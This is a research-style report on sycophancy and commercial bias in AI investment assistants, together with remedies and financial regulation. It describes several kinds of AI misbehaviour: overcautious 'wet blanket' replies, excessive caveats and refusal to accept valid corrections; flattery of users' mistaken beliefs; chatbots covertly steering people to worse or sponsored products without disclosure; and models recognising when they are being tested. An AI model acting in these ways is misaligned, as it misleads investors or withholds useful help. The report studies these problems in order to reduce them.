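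The average movement of 10 to 16 percentage points includes people who answered the same way twice. Among those who changed their answer, the recommended allocation to shares moved by 24 to 35 points. Random variation explains little of this, because repeating an identical prompt moved the advice by only 0.6 to 4.2 points.

Some of this movement is legitimate, and the researchers used a standard formula from the theory of testing to estimate how much:

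estimated attitude = predicted answer + λ × (stated answer − predicted answer)

The predicted answer is what the client's age, wealth and other facts would suggest. λ (lambda) is the weight that her own answer deserves beyond those facts, and it is calculated as

λ = (reliability − R²) / (1 − R²)

Reliability is the correlation between people's two answers, which is 0.47, and R² is the share of the variation in answers that the facts predict, which is 0.21. These give λ = 0.33. If the facts predict level 2 on the four-level scale and the client picks level 3, the best estimate of her attitude is about 2.33. Several models moved their recommendation by 28 points for each level, when they should have moved it by only about 9.

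The calculation counts every change of answer as noise, although the 2008 financial crisis happened between the two interviews and must have changed some people's minds for good reasons. A laboratory study that repeated its question after six months, with no crisis in between, found changes of a similar size.

One of the audit's checks suggests that this is not sycophancy. If the models were deferring to the user, their advice should swing more when the prompt is written in the client's voice than when it describes her. Among the first 100 households, using the client's voice increased the swing in three models, reduced it in three and left it unchanged in one. The largest increase was about 2.5 points, in Mistral Large 4. The models seem to treat the answer as a precise measurement, regardless of who reports it.

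Assistants can also follow a client's stated risk tolerance to extremes. In another part of the audit, when clients rated their willingness to take risks at 0 out of 10, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash put nothing into shares for any of the 100 clients, regardless of age or wealth. That would suit the investor saving for a flat but could be a poor choice for a nervous person of the same age who won't need the money until she retires.

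Asking the client to confirm her answer worked much better than warning the models that the answer might be unreliable. In a scripted test, one clarifying question cut the average swing from 33.5 points to 1.9 when the client corrected her answer. When she confirmed that her attitude had changed, the models still adjusted their advice. The script assumed that clients know which answer is right, but knowing this may be the hardest part in practice.

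### Facts the investor leaves out

People often don't tell an assistant what it needs to know. IBTimes UK's example is someone who asks only where to invest a spare $50 a month. On the Chinese platform that Ecker and colleagues studied, differences between users explained most of the variation in the answers' characteristics, which fits the idea that the quality of advice depends heavily on how people ask.

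Choukhmane and colleagues replaced the respondents' messages with an "academic" prompt that set out the person's finances in detail, mentioned life-cycle planning and told the model to act in the user's best interest. GPT-5.2's advice then kept spending steadier and relied less on rules of thumb, so the job-loss advice was at least partly a result of how people had asked. The prompt changed both the facts and the instructions, so it is hard to know which change helped. It did not get the model to rebalance portfolios more actively, so that fault must have another cause.

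More detail doesn't always make advice more consistent. In the risk-tolerance audit, adding three questions about money reduced the variation in only some models, and mostly made the advice more cautious.

Four versions of the question from the investor with $40,000 would help distinguish missing information from sycophancy. She could mention the flat or leave it out, and sound excited or neutral about the battery maker. If the assistant suggests shares whenever she leaves out the flat, regardless of her tone, the problem is missing information. If she mentions the flat and the assistant recommends savings when she sounds neutral but shares when she sounds excited, the problem is sycophancy.

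A good adviser would ask for the missing fact, but approval training could discourage that question if raters prefer an immediate answer over a request for more details. The simulation by Choukhmane and colleagues couldn't show this, because it turned the model's first reply straight into a portfolio.

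## How can training and design reduce the trade-off?

If approval training discourages an assistant from asking what the $40,000 is for, its developer can change the examples the model learns to copy, the rewards, or the instructions it receives during use, or can refuse to launch it. Researchers have tried remedies at each of these points, though seldom on financial questions, and they have rarely measured whether users liked the corrected assistant less. Yang and colleagues suggest starting with the text that developers choose for pretraining and instruction tuning, because the open models they studied were sycophantic before preference training.

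### Examples in which the user's opinion is irrelevant

*Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, describes an early remedy. The researchers turned labelled examples from 17 public datasets into true or false claims, for instance that "this movie is great" expresses a positive sentiment. To each claim they added an invented person, such as a linguistics professor, who agreed or disagreed with it. The right answer depended only on the claim. They then trained Google's Flan-PaLM models on a mixture of these examples and ordinary instruction data, which took only about 20 minutes on 64 chips for the smallest model.

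After the training, the four models repeated users' opinions on politics, philosophy and language research between 4.7% and 10.0% less often. Another test used false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. Before the training, nearly all the models rejected the sums when the user gave no view but accepted them when the user agreed with them. Afterwards, the three larger models rejected them almost every time, although the training examples contained no mathematics. The smallest model got worse and agreed with every false sum.

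The method works only on claims that the model can already classify correctly as true or false. For other claims, the correct answers are effectively random to the model, and training may teach it to guess whenever a user expresses an opinion. Wei and colleagues therefore removed those claims. Without this step, one of the larger models behaved erratically.

This limits what the method can do for investors. A developer could write examples about a fund's fee or whether a single company can fail, but nobody can label as true or false the claim that the battery maker will beat the market. The examples would also have to teach a model to ignore her confidence in the company but consider her plan to buy a flat. Wei and colleagues didn't test financial advice or ask users what they thought of the retrained models. When Zhao and colleagues retrained a model on finance examples, its accuracy barely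 changed.

### Changing what earns a reward

Better-informed raters would help. In the invented example, 60% of raters believed that the battery maker could not fail, and the agreeing answer won 60% of comparisons. If every rater had known that the company could fail, that answer would have won only 30%. Training at β = 0.5 would then have cut the probability of agreement from 0.30 to 0.07, instead of raising it to 0.49.

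For financial advice, a developer could give raters the company's filings, a calculator and a description of the client, or hire qualified advisers as raters. Either option costs far more than collecting thumbs-up ratings from users. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that even raters with no special knowledge may do better than users if they didn't write the question.

The same paper proposes subtracting a penalty when an answer agrees with a false belief:

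corrected reward = r(y) − λ × A(y)

A(y) is 1 if answer y agrees with the false belief and 0 if it doesn't, and λ is the size of the penalty. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is

λ = β × ln(M(agree) / M(correct))

where M(agree) is the average of exp(r/β) over the agreeing answers that the old model would give, and M(correct) is the same average over its correcting answers. If the formula gives a negative number, no penalty is needed. With only two answers, λ equals the gap between their rewards, 0.405 in the invented example. The probability of agreement then stays at 0.30 however hard the developer trains. The penalty stops approval training from making the model worse, but the model still endorses the plan 30% of the time, as it did before.

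The penalty also lowers approval somewhat. At β = 0.1, the assistant without the penalty agrees 96% of the time. If raters compared one answer from each assistant, they would prefer the one without the penalty about 57% of the time, a difference that a company would notice in an A/B test. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the models that avoid the increase, the one trained with the penalty is closest to what approval training would have produced, so the penalty should preserve most of the other things that raters liked. They did not train a model this way, but they cite an earlier experiment that reduced sycophancy by subtracting an agreement score when choosing the best of several answers.

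The developer also has to know that the user's belief is false, because a penalty on all agreement would discourage the assistant from agreeing with an investor who has correctly decided to keep her deposit in savings. The developer needs a detector that recognises agreement as well, which is difficult because a sentence like "Battery makers have had a remarkable decade" could be a neutral fact or an implicit endorsement of the user's plan. A model trained against a faulty detector may learn to endorse the plan in ways that the detector misses.

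Anthropic has used a written standard instead of raters. It identified the ways people push back in conversations about relationships, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or giving a lot of one-sided detail, and wrote artificial scenarios based on them. Claude produced two responses to each scenario, and a separate copy of Claude graded them against the company's constitution, which describes how the model should behave.

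By Anthropic's own measurement, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in conversations about relationships, and it improved in other areas too. That is encouraging for finance, which the new training scenarios didn't cover. But a lot changes between two versions of a model, and Anthropic says it can't tell how much of the improvement came from this training. Anthropic also doesn't report whether users liked the new answers more or less.

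### Where a correctness reward stops

Deciding whether to put the whole deposit into the battery maker involves several questions, and a developer can check the answers to only some of them.

| Part of the question | What could check the answer |
|---|---|
| How much is left if the shares halve? | Arithmetic ($20,000) |
| How much would savings at 4% a year be worth after two years? | Arithmetic (about $43,260) |
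| How fast did the company's revenue grow last year? | Its filings |
| Does the plan suit someone who needs the money in two years? | A marking scheme written by experts |
| Will the shares beat the savings account? | Nothing, at the time of training |

A program can reward the first three, but for the fourth, somebody has to decide that any answer endorsing the plan fails once the investor has mentioned the flat. Most advisers would accept that rule. They would start to disagree about a less extreme plan, such as putting a fifth of her long-term savings into the company, and the reward would then measure whether whoever wrote the marking scheme approves of the answer.

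An assistant could also mislead her without stating anything false if it reported the revenue growth and left out the possible loss. A developer could give the full reward only to answers that include both facts, but every such requirement depends on someone's judgement about which facts matter.

Rewarding a model for correct answers doesn't reliably make it more candid about everything else. Yang and colleagues tested OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 and found that sycophancy scores rose during the last training stage, which used such rewards, in five of six comparisons. Three of those rises were 1.5 percentage points or less.

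### Feedback after the consequences

Delayed feedback addresses the weakness of approval more directly. A customer who rates an assistant right after a conversation is partly predicting how her purchase will turn out, so the assistant can earn a better rating by raising her hopes. Liang and colleagues had another model simulate the result of the purchase before the rating, so that exaggeration no longer improved it. They argue that this holds even if the simulation is inaccurate, as long as its errors don't depend on what the assistant told the customer.

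They tested the result on 200 people, who shopped in ten invented scenarios with help from one of two versions of Llama-3-8B. Participants rated the assistant before and after learning whether the product met their needs, and buyers could then return it. The real score, described earlier, is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable product.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on delayed ratings |
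|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Immediate approval was only 0.05 points lower for the more honest assistant, a difference that could easily be chance with about 100 people in each group. This is the best evidence that training can remove much of the harm with almost no loss of approval. But the participants read prepared replies about products they didn't really need, and one fact was enough to show whether the assistant had misled them.

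There is no such fact for investments, so the simulator has to generate a future, and what the rater sees depends on the returns it assumes. Suppose that savings pay 4% a year and a broad fund earns 6% on average, with a volatility of 16%. The battery maker's shares have a volatility of 40% and move partly with the fund and partly independently. The next table compares a simulator that assumes the shares earn 6% a year on average with one that assumes 15%, ignoring taxes and fees.

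| Result | Shares earn 6% on average | Shares earn 15% on average |
|---|---|---|
| Shares beat savings over two years | 41% | 53% |
| $40,000 in shares is worth under $30,000 after two years | 33% | 24% |
| Shares beat the fund over thirty years | 16% | 58% |
| $40,000 in shares is worth under $40,000 after thirty years | 62% | 21% |

(In the 6% column, the shares usually lose to a fund with the same average return because a few enormous gains account for much of the average.)

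If each rater saw one simulated future and preferred whichever investment had done better, training would discourage the investor's plan with the first simulator and encourage it with the second. A simulator's errors don't encourage the assistant to exaggerate, but they can still train it to give bad advice. A model that had learned about battery makers from enthusiastic news coverage might well assume a return of about 15%. The problem is worse over thirty years than over two, because the difference in assumed returns compounds.

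Showing raters the whole range of possible outcomes would be safer than showing them one, because their judgement would depend less on which investment happens to do best. With either simulator, the investor has at least a 24% chance of losing more than a quarter of her deposit, and most people saving for a flat would probably reject such a plan. For a thirty-year investment, raters would still need to see several sets of assumptions, since the choice between them matters so much.

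Liang and colleagues didn't test investing, but they acknowledge that decisions with several stages would need simulations that adapt as events unfold. A long-term investment is such a decision, since an investor may sell in a panic in year three, or lose her job in year ten and need the money.

### Designing the conversation

A company that can't retrain a model can still change how the assistant handles what the investor tells it. For example, the assistant could separate her message into facts (she has $40,000 and wants a flat in two years), preferences (she will accept some risk) and beliefs about the world (the battery maker cannot fail). It would base its recommendation on the facts and preferences, and address the belief when explaining its answer.

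In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) provide some support for separating them. They gave GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly, and added a claim supporting a plausible wrong answer. The models followed the claim more often when it came from an apparently credible source than when it came from the user. When the user and the source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer chose the source's answer more often than the user's.

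So an assistant that looks up the battery maker's accounts, and labels them as such, may give them more weight than the investor's opinion. But it needs to look them up itself. When users merely claimed that a wrong answer came from a lookup tool, most of the models were nearly as likely to follow it as when the tool had actually returned it. An investor who has misread the annual report could therefore sway the assistant just by saying that her figure came from the report.

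In the same experiment, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad told the models that only an independent grader, not the user, would read their answers. The user's false belief influenced the answers about as much as before. Having the assistant draft its advice in private is therefore unlikely to help if the draft is based on the same message. The assistant would have to write the draft without seeing the user's opinion of the company.

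Having the assistant ask for missing information is probably the most useful change for an investor. In *Same Person, Different Advice*, a single clarifying question nearly eliminated the swings in advice caused by a mistaken answer about risk, and Choukhmane and colleagues' structured prompt improved GPT-5.2's advice on spending. A finance app could require clients to say when they need the money and what other savings they have before it recommends an investment. Some people would find this annoying, though neither study measured how many.

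An assistant should also say how uncertain it is. "There is perhaps a one-in-three chance that you would lose more than a quarter of your deposit" is more useful than "this is risky", if the assistant also explains where the estimate comes from. Saying this may lower users' approval somewhat, because in Takayanagi and colleagues' study, the advisers that participants preferred to use sounded more positive and less uncertain.

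Prompts can also invite disagreement. According to Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, Cheng's team found that telling a model to begin its answer with "wait a minute" made it more critical. Their work concerned personal conflicts, and the article gives no figures for the effect's size or users' opinions of the answers. Investors can invite disagreement too, as in Powdthavee's fraud experiment.

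### Tests before launch

None of these measures protects users if a company launches a model without testing it for sycophancy, as OpenAI did with its GPT-4o update. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* points out that OpenAI's Model Spec, the document setting out how its models should behave, already included the instruction "don't be sycophantic". A rule like this protects users only if the company tests its models for sycophancy and can stop the launch of any that fail.

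OpenAI and Anthropic now publish system cards, which report on a model's abilities and safety when it is released. The results below are the developers' measurements of their own products.

OpenAI claimed "significant advances" in minimising sycophancy when it released GPT-5 in 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that can block even internal use of a model, which is the kind of power a sycophancy test would need. But the seven points in the card's safety overview concern matters such as hacking, monitoring and staying within authorised limits, and don't mention sycophancy. (OpenAI may still have tested for it.)

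In its June 2026 assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that sycophancy had "markedly improved" since Sonnet 4.6. In July, it reported that Claude Opus 5 had the best results so far on its automated audit of behaviour and scored particularly highly for following the constitution. Such scores may overstate how well a model behaves in real use if it recognises when it is being tested. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 could largely distinguish tests from real use, although this had only modest effects on its behaviour.

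Anthropic's stress tests continue real conversations, which makes them harder to recognise as tests. The company says it plans new evaluations for high-stakes areas, which it says include some financial questions.

A general sycophancy score can't show that a model is safe for investors, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted enthusiasm for frauds but gave way on company accounts. Before launching an assistant that gives investment advice, developers could present it with the same client twice, once neutral and once excited about a share, and block the launch if the excitement makes it endorse unsuitable plans more often. Reliably detecting a rise in these endorsements from 5% to 10% would take about 430 separate conversations of each kind. The test should also include excited clients whose plans are sound, because otherwise a model could pass by objecting to every plan.

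### Assistants that disagree too much

Training an assistant not to flatter users can make it too reluctant to change its answers. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad tested this with questions where, half the time, the model had been right and someone proposed a wrong answer, and half the time the model had been wrong and someone proposed the right one. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When a source described as trustworthy proposed the answer, Opus 5 still adopted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5.

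Opus 5 may have been surer of its answers, so the comparison between models isn't conclusive. The researchers also instructed each model not to be sycophantic. The instructions mentioned only the user, but they made the models less willing to follow trustworthy sources as well as the user. The two declines were closely correlated (0.87) in the four commercial models. In smaller open models, disabling a tiny set of the weights that supported sycophancy also weakened the effect of corrections from reliable sources.

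The assistant might then fail to reconsider when an investor brings real news about the battery maker, or question her sound decision just because it was hers.

Training can reduce the trade-off between approval and accuracy. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested 1,000 cases in which the model first answered wrongly and the user tentatively suggested the right answer. Models trained with the paper's method, which is meant to develop critical reasoning rather than blanket scepticism, accepted the correction between 64.8% and 79.6% of the time, depending on the model. Llama 2 accepted slightly more corrections when it was simply asked to reason step by step (75.2%) than when it was trained with the new method (72.1%), but step-by-step prompting did little to prevent sycophancy. The paper didn't test investment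 advice.

Excessive warnings are another form of overcorrection. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 gave slightly more "wet blanket" responses than its predecessor, meaning ones that were too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, was less likely to add excessive or judgemental caveats. Too many warnings can lead people to keep their long-term savings in cash, and no one will record this as a failure of the assistant.

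An assistant can also resist a client so firmly that it ignores her wishes, as models did in *Same Person, Different Advice* when told to put less trust in clients' answers about risk. If the investor can afford to lose $2,000 and would enjoy owning shares in the battery maker, the assistant should explain the risk and help her buy them.

### Can tone alone make candour popular?

Tone and content can vary separately. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* labels praise separately from agreement, since a model can call a question insightful and still give the right answer. A model can also side with users without sounding flattering. Stanford University's article notes that sycophantic models rarely told users outright that they were right, and instead expressed support in neutral, academic language.

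If an assistant can agree with users while sounding detached, it should also be able to disagree with them kindly. Anthropic attributes its newer models' improved behaviour in conversations about suicide and self-harm partly to their being better at acknowledging a user's beliefs with empathy without reinforcing them. This is again the company's own account, and the subject is very different from financial advice. Shi and colleagues' experiments with instructions also suggest that kindness need not reduce accuracy.

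Kinder wording could reverse the direction of training on the investor's question even if it made the correcting answer only modestly more popular. Suppose it persuaded an extra 15% of the raters in each group to choose that answer. The agreeing answer would then win 65% of the time among raters who share her mistaken belief and 15% among those who don't, or 45% of comparisons overall instead of 60%. Training at β = 0.5 would lower the probability of agreement from 0.30 to 0.22, instead of raising it to 0.49 as it would with the original wording.

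The 15% figure is an assumption that would be fairly cheap to test. Researchers could write the same advice in several tones and ask people with real savings to choose between each version and an answer that agrees with them. Some would probably prefer the agreeing answer however well the advice was written, because they wanted permission to buy the shares.

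## Do disclosure and financial rules protect investors?

Training an assistant on approval can bias its advice towards what the investor already believes. A company that profits from her decision can bias the advice towards its own products, whatever she believes. These pressures can conflict. For example, a bank's assistant, like a human adviser on commission, might talk her out of buying the battery maker's shares in order to sell her an overpriced fund instead.

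Investors can partly protect themselves from flattery by not revealing their own opinions when they ask for advice, but they can't remove the influence of a sales target they have never seen. The usual remedy is to tell them who profits so that they can discount the advice. In experiments so far, this disclosure has helped little.

### Two funds on the same index

Greubel and colleagues ran the closest test involving an investment decision, in April and May 2026. In the main experiment, 2,100 people played investors. In each of six periods, they received 100 units of experimental money and decided how much to put into an invented share index. The rest went into an account that paid no interest. The participants then chose between two funds that tracked the index. Fund A charged 2 units per payment plus 9% of the final value, and fund B charged 6 units per payment plus 3% of the final value.

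If an investor pays in x each period, a fund with order fee f and final charge c leaves her with

final value = (x − f) × (1 − c) × G

G is what one unit invested in every period would have grown to. It depends on the market, but it is the same for both funds because they track the same index. The better fund therefore depends only on the fees and the size of the payments. If A has the lower order fee and the higher final charge, A is better whenever

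x < (f(B) × (1 − c(B)) − f(A) × (1 − c(A))) / (c(A) − c(B))

Suppose fund A charges $1 per order and 2% of the balance at the end, and fund B charges $5 and 1%. The threshold is (5 × 0.99 − 1 × 0.98) / 0.01, or $397 a period. Fund A dominates for payments below that amount, and fund B dominates for payments above it. Before any growth, an investor who pays in $200 keeps $195.02 of each payment with A and $193.05 with B. If she pays in $1,000, she keeps $979.02 with A and $985.05 with B.

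In the experiment, the threshold was about 67 units. Of the participants who received no advice, 63.7% chose the better fund. Others first talked to a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini. The researchers had instructed it to steer undecided people subtly towards one randomly chosen fund and never to mention this. With neutral instructions, the same model identified the better fund in 99% of 1,000 trials.

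The table shows the percentage of investors who chose the better fund, depending on which fund their adviser was promoting.

| Source of advice | Promoting the better fund | Promoting the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, presented neutrally | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot, presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Another participant, on commission | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Financial adviser, on commission | 82.2% | 38.4% |

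Compared with no advice, the neutral chatbot raised the share of correct choices by 23.6 percentage points or lowered it by 29.3. It swayed people more in both directions than lay advisers did. The comparison with professional advisers is less certain, because only 200 investors consulted one.

Investors using the bank's chatbot knew that another participant, playing the bank, could earn a bonus depending on their choice. This disclosure made no detectable difference. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, disclosure raised correct choices by an estimated 0.8 points. The margin of error allows for a benefit of up to about 9 points, which would still undo less than a third of the harm.

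But the disclosure left out the size of the bonus and which fund would trigger it, so investors had a reason to be suspicious without knowing which fund to suspect. "We earn more if you choose fund A" might work better. The stakes were also tiny. By the formula above, the wrong fund cost a participant less than 9 pence on average, while the bank's bonus was £2.50. Someone protecting a deposit would probably check the fees more carefully.

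Financial knowledge gave only limited protection. The participants who invested enough to make B the better fund were also more financially literate on average, and 87.7% of them chose correctly without advice. When a chatbot promoted the worse fund, only about 48% did. (Some of them may have chosen B simply because its percentage charge was lower, so the first figure may overstate how well they understood the problem.)

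The chatbot's bias came from its instructions, not from training on engagement or sales, so the experiment shows how readily people follow biased advice but provides little evidence on whether tuning would produce the bias. Participants rated their satisfaction with the neutral chatbot at 4.08 out of 5 when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one. This is encouraging because training on those ratings would have favoured the better advice, whereas training on the bank's bonus would have favoured whichever fund paid it. But these investors had no favourite fund at the start, so a chatbot had few existing preferences to flatter.

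### When a sponsor pays for the recommendation

OpenAI began piloting adverts in ChatGPT in January 2026, as Maier, Sopa and colleagues note in *Just Ask for a Table* (2026). In the sponsorship experiments described here, researchers told models, with varying firmness, to favour certain products. The results show what a company could do with an assistant, but they aren't evidence about how ChatGPT's adverts work.

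In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 American e-book readers choose a book from a real catalogue in which a random fifth of the books were marked as sponsored. Some participants used a search engine, and the rest talked to one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The last column shows how accurately people identified the promoted books, counting anyone who noticed no bias as zero.

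| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books listed first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books listed first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

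Moving from search to chat made little difference by itself, but sponsored choices more than doubled when the chatbot was told to persuade. The warning and labels may have helped a little, but the 5.7-point difference has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, so it could be chance.

The labels may have done so little because a label on the promoted book doesn't show readers that the chatbot has talked down the alternatives. Conversations were most likely to end in a sponsored choice when the model added caveats to the other books or described them flatly. An assistant paid to sell shares could do the same by remarking that savings accounts struggle to keep up with inflation and then describing the shares without caveats, and every sentence might be true.

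However, steering readers to a sponsored book may do them little harm. A randomly sponsored novel may be just as enjoyable as the one they would otherwise have chosen, and persuaded participants were no less likely to keep their book when offered a dollar instead. Salvi and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the results extend to financial products. People may scrutinise a larger purchase more closely, but a fund is also harder for them to judge than a book description.

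A label can also fail because people don't notice it. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) put personalised adverts into replies from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. Of the 60 participants shown a disclosure, 29 neither noticed it nor clicked on it, and only four clicked to find out more.

A company also cannot safely leave disclosure to the model. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) told 23 models that certain airlines were sponsors and suggested, without insisting, that the models favour them. The models then had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a similar one at roughly half the price. Eighteen of them recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. On average, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%. In a second test, the customer had already chosen an unsponsored flight. When models brought up a sponsored alternative,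 they failed to disclose the sponsorship in about 65% of cases on average, though the researchers found no false statements about either flight.

Maier and colleagues repeated these tests on ten open models and two of the original ones. They found the same broad pattern, but the exact rates can change a lot. GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight 45% of the time, compared with about 71% implied by the original results, perhaps because OpenAI had changed the model in between. Three small choices in the testing software, which the original paper didn't describe, each changed a result by tens of percentage points.

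In the same study, when the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% in the open models and from 53.0% to zero in the two OpenAI models. An investor choosing between funds could also ask for a table, but it would need to show what she would have left after all fees, because seeing each fee wasn't enough for participants in the two-fund experiment.

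A comparison helps the investor only if one of the options is right for her. In another test, the system prompt told models to promote payday lenders, and a user described being in financial distress. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted a payday lender in all 200 trials, and the open models did so in 95.8%. A table of lenders would show which loan was cheapest, but it might not show that the user shouldn't take any of them. Similarly, a table of battery makers wouldn't show the investor that her deposit belongs in savings.

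### Favourites that nobody paid for

Assistants also favour some products even when no sponsor is involved. *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation* (Zhi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) put 16,200 investment questions to seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five times each. It measured concentration with the Gini index, which is 0 when a model recommends every product equally often and approaches 1 when a few products receive almost all the recommendations. The index averaged about 0.93 for the amounts invested and was highest for shares, where Apple and Microsoft were favourites across the models. Instructions intended to remove the bias did not eliminate it.

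A high Gini score doesn't always mean bad advice. An adviser who recommended the same cheap global fund to nearly everyone would score close to 1 and give most of them good advice. Concentration is more worrying when the recommendations are for single shares. The researchers also tested models that are old by late 2026 and told them to give only names and amounts, which left no room for a warning.

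Companies can exploit such preferences without paying the developer. Outside finance, *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) found that models favoured well-known brands, but that claims of authority in a rival's product description, some of them fabricated, could overcome this. Once one brand made such claims, the models recommended none of the brands that didn't. When every brand made them, the models favoured the famous one again. A fund company could presumably make similar claims on its web pages. The assistant's developer would then have no payment to disclose, and might not know that anything had influenced the answer.

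Disclosing approval training has the same problem. A company could truthfully say, "We trained this assistant partly on users' ratings," but an investor couldn't tell from that whether a particular answer was too optimistic.

### Who has to follow the rules

Financial rules go further than disclosure by regulating the advice itself. The table gives the main duties in simplified form.

| Rule | Who must follow it | What it requires |
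|---|---|---|
| US fiduciary duty | Investment advisers covered by the Investment Advisers Act | Act in the client's best interest |
| US Regulation Best Interest | Brokers recommending securities to retail customers | Consider costs and reasonably available alternatives, as well as disclosing conflicts |
| EU suitability rules (MiFID II) | Firms that give investment advice | Check suitability, manage conflicts and consider equivalent products |
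| UK Consumer Duty | Firms regulated by the Financial Conduct Authority | Act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and avoid causing foreseeable harm |

Greubel and colleagues explain that in the United States, the standard a firm must meet depends on its function and regulatory status, and that using AI doesn't change it. In the EU, automating advice doesn't reduce a firm's responsibility for it. Greubel and colleagues also cite the SEC's position that a broker may not recommend the more expensive of two otherwise equal products. A broker whose chatbot promoted the more expensive fund would therefore have a serious problem even if the broker had disclosed its bonus. At least in principle, these duties also cover flattery, because the suitability of advice doesn't depend on whether a commission or a user's enthusiasm produced it.

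The same words from a general assistant may break none of these rules if its developer is neither a registered adviser nor a broker. But an unregistered developer may still need permission if it gives regulated advice. American law defines an adviser as, roughly, someone in the business of advising others about securities for compensation. A developer can argue that it sells a general-purpose tool, but that argument is weaker if it charges for an assistant that tells a particular client which shares to buy.

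In the EU, investment advice means a personal recommendation about a particular financial instrument. A chatbot that uses someone's circumstances to recommend a specific fund would generally be giving investment advice, but one that recommends only a service provider may not be. Britain also distinguishes advice on a particular investment from general guidance. "Keep money you need in two years in savings" is guidance, whereas "put your $40,000 into this company" is much closer to regulated advice. A developer that wants to stay outside the rules in Europe therefore has a reason to make its assistant discuss types of investment rather than specific products, which would be better for this investor.

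Broader laws fill only part of the gap. The American Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive commercial practices, which Wu and colleagues note can include presenting a paid ranking as an objective one. That prohibition is much harder to apply to an assistant that sincerely overpraises the battery maker. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has generally required companies to tell users when they are dealing with AI, but not whose interests the AI serves. The Act's ban on manipulative systems applies only under strict conditions, and the Act doesn't expressly list personalised investment advice as a high-risk use.

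A firm that owes its clients a duty has to test its assistant's recommendations, because copying the duty into the assistant's instructions isn't enough to fulfil it. When Wu and colleagues told models to act only in the customer's interest, many did recommend fewer sponsored flights, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini usually recommended more, often more than 90% of the time. A firm also can't assume that an assistant is neutral just because nobody told it to sell, since models have favoured the interests of the executive they report to without being told to.

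### The conflict rule that the SEC withdrew

The SEC has looked at engagement as well as advice. In August 2021 it asked for comments on "digital engagement practices", such as behavioural prompts and game-like features in trading apps. In July 2023 it proposed rules on conflicts of interest in predictive data analytics, a category that includes AI. The rules would have required brokers and advisers to evaluate the conflicts that such technology created, and to eliminate or neutralise any that put the firm's interests ahead of investors'. According to Vedder Price's *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules* (2025), the aim was to stop firms using the technology to influence investors' behaviour in ways that benefited the firm and harmed investors.

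The proposal never took effect. The SEC withdrew it and 13 others, effective 17 June 2025, and stated in *Withdrawal of Proposed Regulatory Actions* (SEC, 2025) that it doesn't intend to issue final versions. Swan and Appelman (2025) point out in *SEC Withdraws 14 Pending Rule Proposals* that a replacement would need a new proposal and a new round of public comment.

The best argument for such a rule is that it would cover behaviour that never amounts to a recommendation. Suppose a trading app earns money from each trade and trains its assistant to increase daily visits, so the assistant sends the investor regular updates on the battery maker. If it never tells her to buy, the duties attached to recommendations may not apply, even if the updates lead her to trade too much. The withdrawn rule would have required the app's owner to look for that conflict of interest. It also wouldn't have let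 firms rely on disclosure alone, which seems sensible given how little disclosure achieved in the experiments.

In 401(k) Specialist's *SEC Pulls Back 14 Proposed Rules from Prior Administration*, the Insured Retirement Institute, an insurance industry group, criticises "broad and prescriptive compliance burdens" on the use of technology. Alston & Bird's *SEC Withdraws Multiple Rule Proposals* (2025) adds that many of the withdrawn proposals would have increased advisers' risk of being found in violation, including during SEC examinations.

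Rules that burden firms can also hurt investors if a firm responds by withdrawing a useful assistant. In the two-fund experiment, only 28.1% of the people who invested smaller amounts chose the better fund without advice, compared with 74.4% when the neutral chatbot promoted it. Existing duties already cover unsuitable recommendations by brokers and advisers, and the proposal wouldn't have applied to a general assistant whose developer was neither a broker nor an adviser. A new rule is therefore easier to justify for engagement features than for recommendations.

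Greubel and colleagues propose a narrower rule, under which a firm should not recommend a dominated product unless it documents why that client is an exception, and should keep a record of the alternatives it considered. The rule would be fairly easy to check, and it doesn't depend on the investor understanding a disclosure. It would catch a recommendation of the worse fund, but not advice to put a house deposit into the battery maker's shares, because savings don't dominate the shares.

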